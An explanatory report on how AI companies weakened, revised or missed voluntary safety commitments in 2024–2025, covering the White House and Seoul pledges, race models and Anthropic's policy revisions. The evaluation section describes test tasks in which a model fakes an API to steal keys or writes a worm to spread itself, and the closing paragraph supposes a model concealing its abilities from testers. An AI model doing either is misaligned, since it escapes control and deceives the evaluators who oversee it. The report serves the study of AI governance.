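# Weakened, revised and missed voluntary AI safety commitments, 2024–2025

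## What the companies had promised

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to limit the dangers of their products where no law yet requires it. They mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The worry is that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or could escape human control. In 2023 and 2024 the leading companies promised to test for these dangers, publish what they found, protect their models against theft and, if necessary, withhold a model. During 2024 and 2025 several of them rewrote or narrowed promises, kept them late or did not keep them. People disagree about how much of this was due to competition and how much to companies learning from experience.

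The companies made their promises in two agreements with governments and in policies that each company wrote for itself. The wording gave the companies more discretion than the announcements suggested.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments that the Biden administration had brokered. According to the preamble to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies have a duty to check that a product is safe before they release it.

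The companies promised that their own staff and outside experts would red-team all major public releases of new models within scope. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. The testers would check whether a model lowers the barriers to chemical, biological or radiological weapons, can find and exploit software flaws, can control physical systems or copy itself, or discriminates. Only the preamble mentions testing before release. The numbered commitment on red-teaming sets no minimum time for the tests and no rule for how a bad result should affect a release.

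The companies promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The companies said they would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. The commitment names no security standard that an outsider could check.

The companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report would cover the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the adversarial testing that helped the companies judge it fit to release. They needed to publish results on dangerous capabilities only so far as it was "responsible" to do so. There was no deadline for a report.

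Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that this excludes any system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently narrower systems too. Under a literal reading, a company could release a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 without owing red-teaming or a report. It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release, though the list of named models supports July 2023. If it means the day of release, a company that only catches up with a rival has promised very little about its new model.

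In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for that round, instead compared new models with the most advanced model of "the company making the commitment". It therefore covered a company's new best model even if GPT-4 was more capable, but not a release less capable than the company's existing best. The text also added qualifications, saying that testers should attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" and that red-teaming and information sharing should be consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

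The companies intended the voluntary commitments to stay in effect until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued later in 2023, did not survive the change of administration, but nobody undid the commitments (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). They were therefore still in effect during the episodes of 2024 and 2025.

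Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some pledges called for third-party oversight without any detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Wang and colleagues call the missing monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. They also found the wording too loose to decide whether a company had complied, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the companies. The average score was 53%.

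### The Seoul commitments

Ten months later, the British and South Korean governments obtained more demanding commitments from sixteen companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced these Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul. Nine of the companies had already made the White House commitments: the seven of July 2023, together with Cohere and IBM. The newcomers were xAI, France's Mistral AI, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies joined in February 2025, days before the next summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

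Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its frontier models, by the summit that opened in Paris on 10 February 2025 (several missed the date). *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), kept in full by the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models come to them. It must also describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds and what it will do if those safeguards fall short.

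The strongest promise is in the fourth of eight paragraphs. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds. The White House text contains no promise to hold a model back. The scope is also wider than in the White House text, because frontier AI here includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, not only those that surpass them. The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming, weight security and public reporting. Companies such as xAI and Mistral, which had never signed the White House commitments, thereby took on much of their substance.

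The commitments are heavily qualified. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk stays below them. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs and qualifies, among other things, testing during training and the involvement of home governments. A company may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

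The commitments let companies change their approaches to meeting the three broad outcomes, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", provided that they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Rewriting a framework is therefore not in itself a breach, but doing so without a public explanation would be. The pause commitment is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may change even that if it gives its reasons. The wording permits this reading, though it seems strained given that governments presented the pause commitment as a firm promise.

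At the time, people inside and outside the companies expected the commitments to be provisional. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science" in her statement for the UK government's announcement. In the same release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said he was pleased that companies had promised to halt models that posed extreme risks, and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany a voluntary promise.

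### How a safety framework works

Three signatories already had frameworks by then. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. In their basic form, these frameworks commit a company to having certain protections in place before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

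OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of that policy, describes how the company checks a new model for biological weapons risk before releasing it. Staff first run automated tests on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea through acquiring and growing the agent to releasing it. One topic is how to troubleshoot a laboratory process. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest danger. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders.

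If the scores are above the warning level, the committee has to decide whether the model has reached the capability threshold that OpenAI calls High. For biology, this means that the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with only a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Counterfactual means beyond what they could have managed with the tools available in 2021. The committee weighs all the evidence, not just the test scores, and can ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators.

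If OpenAI concludes that the model is at High, it must secure the model's weights against theft and, before release, protect against misuse. It might do the latter by training the model to refuse dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, monitoring use so that staff can stop an attacker in time, or restricting access to people the company has reason to trust. A Safeguards Report sets out each plausible route to harm, the measures against it, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.

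The committee can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Company leadership may also decide without the committee, so the committee cannot block a decision by delaying. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For models at the higher threshold, Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

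Much therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful" assistance and whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI interprets both phrases. The 2023 version had a cruder rule. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published shortly before the Paris summit, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation, and could continue developing only those at "high" or below. OpenAI rated o1-preview, a reasoning model released in September 2024, as medium because it could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats. Medium was the highest rating that still allowed release.

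Other companies' frameworks differ more than the shared Seoul text suggests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that existed in December 2025. By its count, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The Seoul promise covered both, but only six frameworks have both kinds of condition (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere's has neither.

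### Who can change a framework, and who checks

The company that wrote a framework can change it, and no government or outside body has a veto at OpenAI or Anthropic. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, as it does for a release. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires approval from the board, a higher level than at OpenAI. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes. Before approving them, the board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that elects part of the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed.

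Revisions have been frequent. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and Google DeepMind lists four between May 2024 and April 2026. These counts are weak evidence of whether protection grew or shrank, since some versions added thresholds or oversight and others only tidied definitions.

The companies also do most of the compliance checking themselves. OpenAI investigates suspected violations reported by employees, and it brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants it and such testing is available. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports from staff, updates its board on them quarterly and commissions an outside review about once a year. That review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

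Law has begun to change this, though too late for most of the events of 2024 and 2025. According to METR, California's Senate Bill 53, passed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and "comply with" a framework, so each developer still writes the rules it must follow. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, to satisfy the Californian law and to summarise its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements, which suggests that those promises remain voluntary.

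### What a model card is for

A framework sets out what a company will do with its models in general. A model card, or system card, describes one model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses, along with the safety tests the company ran and their results. Companies usually keep the White House promise on public reporting by publishing these cards. OpenAI describes its system cards in nearly the same terms as that promise, and lists those it has issued since signing.

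Customers need the card to decide whether a model suits their purpose. For everyone else, it is often the only public evidence that the company carried out the tests its framework requires. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises that for major releases it will publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category of danger and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, it promises to describe the safeguards too. It reserves the right to redact or summarise this information. Because the company writes the card itself, readers usually cannot verify the reported results.

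If a card is published on the day of release, outside researchers can question the tests while people are still deciding whether to adopt the model. When it comes out weeks later, millions of people may already be using the model before anyone outside the company can examine the case for its safety. Neither the White House commitments nor the Preparedness Framework sets a deadline for publishing the information.

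## How competition can wear down a promise, and how to tell

Keeping a safety promise usually takes time. Testing a model, fixing the problems found and writing a report can take weeks, during which the model earns nothing and a rival may release first. According to the race-pressure explanation, pressure to avoid this delay leads companies to cut promised work or rewrite the promise, even when all of them would prefer that everyone did the work. Anyone who applies this explanation to a particular episode has to show that the company gave up some protection and that competition was the reason.

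### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a new model, and each has promised a month of safety testing. Each can do the testing or skip it and release early. The payoffs below are invented profit figures, minus whatever an accident or scandal would cost the company itself.

| | B does the testing | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A does the testing | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
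| A releases early | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B tests, A gets 7 by releasing early and 6 by testing. If B releases early, A gets 3 by doing the same and 1 by testing. So A does better by skipping the tests whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both skip them and get 3 each, half of what they would have had if both had kept their word. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

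Suppose a company that breaks the promise loses f units, through fines or damage to its reputation. If only A has made the promise, B faces no penalty and releases early. A then gets 1 unit if it keeps its promise and 3 − f if it breaks it, so it keeps the promise only if f is above 2. Even then, A ends up with 1 unit and B with 7, so A has a good reason to rewrite the promise if the penalty for rewriting it is smaller than the penalty for breaking it.

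When both companies have promised, a smaller penalty can be enough. Suppose A thinks B will do the testing with probability p. On average A gets 6p + 1(1 − p) by testing and 7p + 3(1 − p) − f by releasing early, so testing is better when p is greater than 2 − f. With a penalty of 1.5, A keeps its promise if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If the penalty is 1 or less, testing is never the better choice for A, even if A is certain that B will test. If it is above 2, testing is better whatever A expects B to do.

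The threat of reputational damage deters a breach only if somebody might notice it. A scandal that would lose a company 3 units, but has an even chance of coming to light, deters about as well as a guaranteed fine of 1.5. Repeated releases also help if B responds to a breach by skipping its own tests from then on, because A gains 1 unit once and loses 3 on every later release. This also requires B to be able to see what A did. An enforced rule for both companies removes the problem more directly, because the only remaining choice is between 6 units each and 3 each.

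The result depends on the payoffs, and real companies do not know theirs. The harm from skipping safety work may also come much later than the gain. In a race game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from earlier work, a company that develops unsafely earns 2.4 in a round against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe company earns 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. The danger builds up over the rounds but does not reduce anyone's earnings along the way.

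### What formal models of the race add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known mathematical version. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

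When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level, s, times its enmity, e. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the one case in n, the number of teams, where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet that could bring teams to this balance, in which each trims its precautions slightly in response to the others until none gains by going further.

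They also found, to their surprise, that disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion, that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any moment and respond to each other, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that can hide its progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Their model seems more relevant to promises about testing and reporting, since companies release a series of AI models and watch what rivals do.

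Fudenberg and Koh also show that whether two competing firms race can depend on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can be stable. At high risk, racing is no longer stable because each firm would itself lose too much in a disaster. Whether a company holds back may therefore depend on how dangerous its leaders think the next model is.

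The models show that well-meaning people could end up cutting safety work without anyone wanting that outcome. They don't establish why any real company changed its policy. *Racing to the Precipice*, for example, models a race with a single finish line and doesn't include promises.

### Can companies hold each other to their word?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, accepted that competition could produce a race to the bottom on safety but argued that companies can often avoid one. They pointed to drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulators, courts, customers and industry bodies penalize drug companies for failures.

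They identified five changes that make cooperation more attractive. In the table above, these are raising p (more trust), the 6 (more to gain together) or the 1 (less to lose if the other side cheats), and lowering the 7 (less to gain by cheating) or the 3 (a worse result if both cheat). A safety promise can affect several of these at once. In its 2018 charter, which they cite, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level general AI first, and to start helping it. If rivals believe that, they have less to fear from being careful.

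Askell and colleagues were less sure that the usual pressures on companies to make products safe were strong enough in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. They also acknowledged that being first may not be worth much, which would weaken the incentive to cut corners.

Later work is similarly divided. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled competing firms that build products on one provider's language model. In the model, competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider could still invest too little, because it did not receive the full value of its safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise argues that competition should encourage safety spending for many types of accident, but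 that frontier companies neglect research on rare catastrophes. Safety frameworks deal mainly with such catastrophes, so evidence that companies compete to make chatbots reliable does little to rebut the race argument about those frameworks.

Most of this work emphasises enforcement. Askell and colleagues contrast two industry self-regulation schemes. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants, and the government regulator can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, has no such backing, and experts generally consider it less successful.

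*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can promise to work safely or openly decline. A rival or an outside institution can slow down developers who promise and then cheat, but those who decline go unpunished. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, private and collective interests conflict if the risk of disaster is roughly between 33% and 78%. In that range, promises backed by penalties greatly reduced unsafe behaviour. However, when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promised and cheated anyway. These results are a concern for the White House and Seoul commitments, which had no penalties.

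*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing through a dangerous period of rapid AI progress. They get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. A promise by one company to slow down achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again. If a rule only makes all three raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls just to 54%, partly because they race faster. Gan chose the 18 months and the 75% as an illustrative scenario and fitted the strength of competition to match the assumed speed, so the figures are not forecasts, and the gap between one company's restraint and a common rule is the more useful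 result.

### The prediction of 2024

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht applied this kind of reasoning to safety frameworks in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, published on 29 July 2024, before most of the episodes in question. They wrote that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Frontier models need enormous computing power, and the investors and technology companies that pay for it expect a return. A developer that seemed willing to shelve a finished model for ethical reasons would lose that money to a less scrupulous rival. So even a company founded for the sake of safety has to behave much like any other business.

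They did not expect public opinion to prevent this. They noted that Meta had no such policy and seemed to have suffered neither serious scrutiny nor commercial harm. (Meta had promised at Seoul two months earlier to publish one.) They concluded that people worried about AI should pay less attention to these policies and more to legislation. The essay *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* was much more favourable to the policies and predicted that they would help governments regulate well, but it also called voluntary action insufficient.

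Competition may not weaken promises as easily as predicted. A company that drops a public promise may lose the trust of staff who joined because of it, and investors or customers could accuse it of having misled them. Large organisations also build teams and routines around their policies, and these take effort to dismantle. The prediction nonetheless has some support from inside the industry, since Anthropic later cited the difficulty of holding back alone. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats the prediction as largely borne out by events up to early 2026, but companies may have weakened their promises for reasons other than competition.

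### Other reasons why a promise might give way

The science of testing was immature when the companies wrote their first frameworks. They had to set thresholds for abilities no model yet had, and choose tests nobody had tried on such models. METR expects developers to update their policies as they understand the risks better and improve their tests. If a company changes its policy for these reasons, it should be able to say what it learned, and some of its revisions should make the rules stricter.

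Politics also changed after the new administration took office in January 2025, and companies had less reason to think that weak promises would lead to strict laws. Federal policy has since continued in the same direction. Gallagher reports that White House recommendations of March 2026 would override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks at federal level. In September 2026, six leading companies signed a new White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord sets no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". These later events cannot have caused changes made in 2024 or 2025. If the political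 climate caused those changes, we would expect companies in different competitive positions to have loosened their promises at about the same time.

Sometimes a commitment was worded so loosely that a company could do less than readers expected without breaking it. In February 2026, OpenAI defended its handling of a coding model by calling a passage of its framework ambiguous, according to Gallagher, while two outside critics thought the meaning was clear. In such cases, the written commitment may never have included the protection readers expected. The company might have chosen vague wording to leave itself room to do less, but committees also tend to write vaguely about unfamiliar subjects.

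Disorganisation is probably an underrated explanation for missed commitments. A young company may have nobody whose job is to finish a report or a framework, and Askell and colleagues note that companies can fail to cooperate without intending to. xAI's first framework, a draft from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and Gallagher dates the fuller version to that August. Disorganisation should make paperwork late even when the delay brings no commercial benefit. Competition may still be the underlying cause if managers had moved everyone to the next release.

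Finally, breaking a voluntary promise carried no fine. Even California's new law has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. The lack of a penalty is not itself a reason to break a promise, but it means that a weak reason, such as a modest saving or a little inconvenience, can be enough. In the two-company example, this is the case where f is close to zero.

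These causes can act together. A company might discover that a test is badly designed, find that replacing it would delay a release, and know that no regulator will object if it drops the test instead.

### Six tests for each episode

The following questions help distinguish between the explanations. They apply both when a company rewrote its policy and when it left the policy unchanged but did not follow it.

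1. Did the required protection fall for the same capability? The comparison has to hold the model's abilities constant. A company may add safeguards every year because its models are becoming more dangerous, while requiring less for any given level of danger than it used to. If it raises a threshold, models between the old and new levels lose protection even though the safeguards above the new level stay the same. For a missing report, the equivalent question is whether the public received less information than the company had promised.

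2. Did the change come just before the rule would have bound the company? The important date is when the old rule would have required something, such as a test, a safeguard or a delay. If the company had already done the work, a change the day before a release relieved it of nothing.

3. Did the company cite evidence or rivals? A company that names its rivals has acknowledged competition as a reason. If it cites evidence, the next step is to see whether it published that evidence and whether the evidence supports the whole change. Stated reasons are weak proof either way, since companies choose them with an audience in mind.

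4. Did it disclose the change? A public list of changes lets outsiders object, and a silent revision can breach the Seoul commitments even if the new rule is sensible. Disclosure does not restore lost protection.

5. Did it tighten anything in exchange? New safeguards count for most when they address the same danger as the ones the company removed. A promise to publish more about a model does not make up for weaker protection of its weights against theft.

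6. Did the change save time or money? Most cuts save something, so the size of the saving matters. A few hours of an employee's time would hardly explain a breach, whereas a month's delay to a major product might. If the change saved nothing, race pressure is an unlikely cause.

A promise has eroded if it now gives less protection than before. The timing of the change, the company's stated reasons and what it saved help show whether competition was the cause. Whether the company disclosed the change and whether it tightened anything are more useful for judging if it was trying to preserve the promise's purpose.

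One change can both refine and erode a promise, because a promise often protects against several things. Suppose a framework requires outside experts to test each model for thirty days. The company finds that they catch almost every problem in the first ten days, so it shortens the period to ten. This refines the promise for common problems, since the tests still catch nearly all of them, but erodes it for a rare danger that takes three weeks to find. The company may have good evidence and sincerely want to spend its money better, but the public still has less protection against that danger.

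Revising a rule shortly before a model release may suggest a competitive motive, but the timing can't prove one. Staff often discover that a rule is unworkable only when they first have to apply it, which is when a model approaches the threshold. Honest corrections will therefore cluster just before rules take effect, as self-serving ones would. The timing could also be a coincidence. If a company releases a major model every three months, a revision on a random day has about a one-in-three chance of falling within the month before a release. Timing is much stronger evidence when the old rule required substantial work, the company had not done it, and the revision removed the requirement without offering evidence that the work was unnecessary.

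## Rewriting rules before they apply: Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times between October 2024 and May 2025. Each revision loosened at least one rule that would have taken effect once a model needed ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards that the policy then set out in detail. Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025, eight days after the last revision. It has published every version of the policy.

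### The rules of 2023

The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. A model counted as ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It had to pause training if tests indicated that a model was ASL-3 and the security required for that level was not ready.

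To test for self-copying, Anthropic planned a set of tasks that would each take an expert about 2 to 8 hours, and gave five examples. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's API to steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm that would spread a language-model agent across badly protected machines. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and would meet the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them substantially.

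Testers also had to allow for how an attacker could improve a stolen model. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could perform the dangerous tasks after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would mean less than $1 million of fine-tuning, better prompting or added software tools.

Anthropic promised to repeat the tests every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed to set the tests so that they gave a warning with a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, for example, the tests should give a warning from 10 units upwards. In the worst case, staff would test the model at just under 10 units, see no warning, and test it again at just under 40, where they would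 see the warning before the model reached 60. Without the buffer, they could test it at just under 60 units and not test it again until almost 240.

### October 2024: fewer fixed rules

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described it as more flexible and said the company was keeping its central commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The changelog at the end of the policy shows what Anthropic replaced and why.

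| Rule | 2023 | October 2024 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying ability | Passing half the tasks triggers ASL-3 | A "checkpoint" that triggers more testing and faster preparation | Ability at this level does not call for ASL-3 |
| Kind of evidence | Tests specified in advance | A written case that the model is far enough below each threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests keep changing |
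| Regular testing | Every three months | Every six months | Teams were putting frequency ahead of quality |
| Drawing out abilities | Allow for extra work worth up to 1% of training cost | Match the effort of a realistic attacker | Specific methods go out of date |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold | Informal forecasts of how much better the model will get | The science cannot yet support a precise figure |

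The change to the self-copying threshold removed the most protection. Under the 2023 policy, a model that reached this threshold needed ASL-3 security and ASL-3 limits on its use, even if it could not help anyone make a weapon. Under version 2.0, a model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. Anthropic then tests for more advanced abilities and "aims" to have met the ASL-3 security standard or to be close to it. The policy does not require Anthropic to finish the security work by then, and the ASL-3 limits on use do not apply.

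Anthropic added a threshold for AI research at the same time. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic set the second condition at a roughly thousandfold rise in the leading model's effective compute in one year, which is about two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate. It estimated that yearly rate at about 35-fold by multiplying the contributions of growth in computing power (about 4.2), better algorithms (2.8) and improvements after training (3).

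The 2023 policy mentioned AI research only in a speculative sketch of ASL-4, so a firm threshold for it, requiring at least ASL-3 security, was a real addition. But the new threshold is higher than the one it partly replaced, since Anthropic treats the 2-to-8-hour tasks as an earlier stage. A model that can do those tasks but cannot replace a junior researcher now gets less protection than it would have under the 2023 rules.

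The move from fixed tests to a written case is harder to judge. The case must cover the likely routes to harm, strong test evidence, a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities, and a forecast of further improvement. If Anthropic cannot make the case, it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold. This is stricter than a fixed test in one respect, because a lack of evidence now counts against release. But an outsider could in principle check whether a model had passed half of a published list of tasks, whereas the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a case is persuasive. The fixed tests were also less firm than they looked, because the 2023 policy let Anthropic replace a test it found too cautious, provided it updated the policy before training resumed.

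The wording also did not quite commit Anthropic to a full assessment every six months, as one commenter pointed out under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Commenters there accepted that Anthropic meant to test at least twice a year. Anthropic promised to test "routinely", without defining the word, and said that a full assessment should "ideally" end within about a month of a model needing one.

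Anthropic gave some cuts less prominence. In 2023, it had promised that ASL-3 security would prevent even states from stealing the weights "without significant expense". Version 2.0 excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, which the company described in the changelog as clarifying which attackers the standard covers. In 2023, Anthropic had also expected experts to spend many dozens of hours red-teaming each subject before a company could use or release an ASL-3 model. In the new version, it asked for red-teaming that demonstrates a result, with no minimum number of hours.

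In exchange, Anthropic promised that staff would write a Capability Report for each full assessment, setting out the evidence on what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report for each upgrade, assessing whether the protections work. Internal teams and outside experts would comment on both reports, and Anthropic would publish summaries when it released a model. It also promised the yearly outside compliance review.

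### What Anthropic admitted about the first year

Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a list of four ways in which it had fallen short of the 2023 policy:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without first changing the policy, which one reading of the old text required.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
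- In one subject area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance.

In three of the four cases, the new policy also removed or relaxed the rule that Anthropic had failed to meet. It doubled the testing interval, dropped the fixed tasks and gave up the numerical buffer. In the fourth case, weak testing methods, Anthropic promised to keep a record of the gaps. A sympathetic reader would say Anthropic was learning from experience, most clearly with the buffer, where it had promised more precision than its tests could deliver. This is less clear for the interval, because being three days late might justify a week or two of leeway, but Anthropic added three months. It said that the delay had produced better tests and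 that the old schedule encouraged rushed ones. That is plausible, but Anthropic published no comparison of the two kinds of test.

On the six tests, version 2.0 reduced protection for self-copying ability and for the margin of error around every threshold, but it added a requirement for AI research. The timing does not look especially suspicious. Anthropic had predicted in 2023 that the ASL-3 rules might start to apply within a year or two, so by October 2024 they seemed close to applying, but it did not release a model under ASL-3 for another seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in between, did not need those safeguards. The quarterly testing schedule, however, was already in force, and relaxing it immediately spared Anthropic up to two rounds of tests a year.

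Anthropic justified the changes by its own experience and did not blame rivals. The list of lapses gives outsiders some evidence for judging the changes to the testing rules. For the self-copying threshold, they have only the company's statement that it no longer believed ASL-3 was necessary. Anthropic disclosed the changes well by industry standards. The new reports tightened the policy substantially, though they inform people about a danger more than they reduce it. The changes to the testing rules look mostly like refinement. Moving the self-copying threshold was erosion, though Anthropic declared it openly, and nothing in the record ties it to a competitor or a particular release.

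### March 2025: the promise to stay one level ahead

In 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left the higher levels for later because it expected any early definition to become outdated. It promised to define the abilities that call for ASL-4, along with tests for their warning signs, before training a model past the point at which the ASL-3 tests gave a warning. It would then do the same for ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models, and so on.

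The order matters because a company that trains an ASL-3 model without knowing what ASL-4 looks like could reach ASL-4 without noticing. If it writes the test after seeing what its model can do, it may also unintentionally set the threshold well above the model's abilities. Anthropic knew the promise would be hard to keep, and warned in 2023 that a model at that level might be aware enough to conceal its abilities during some tests.

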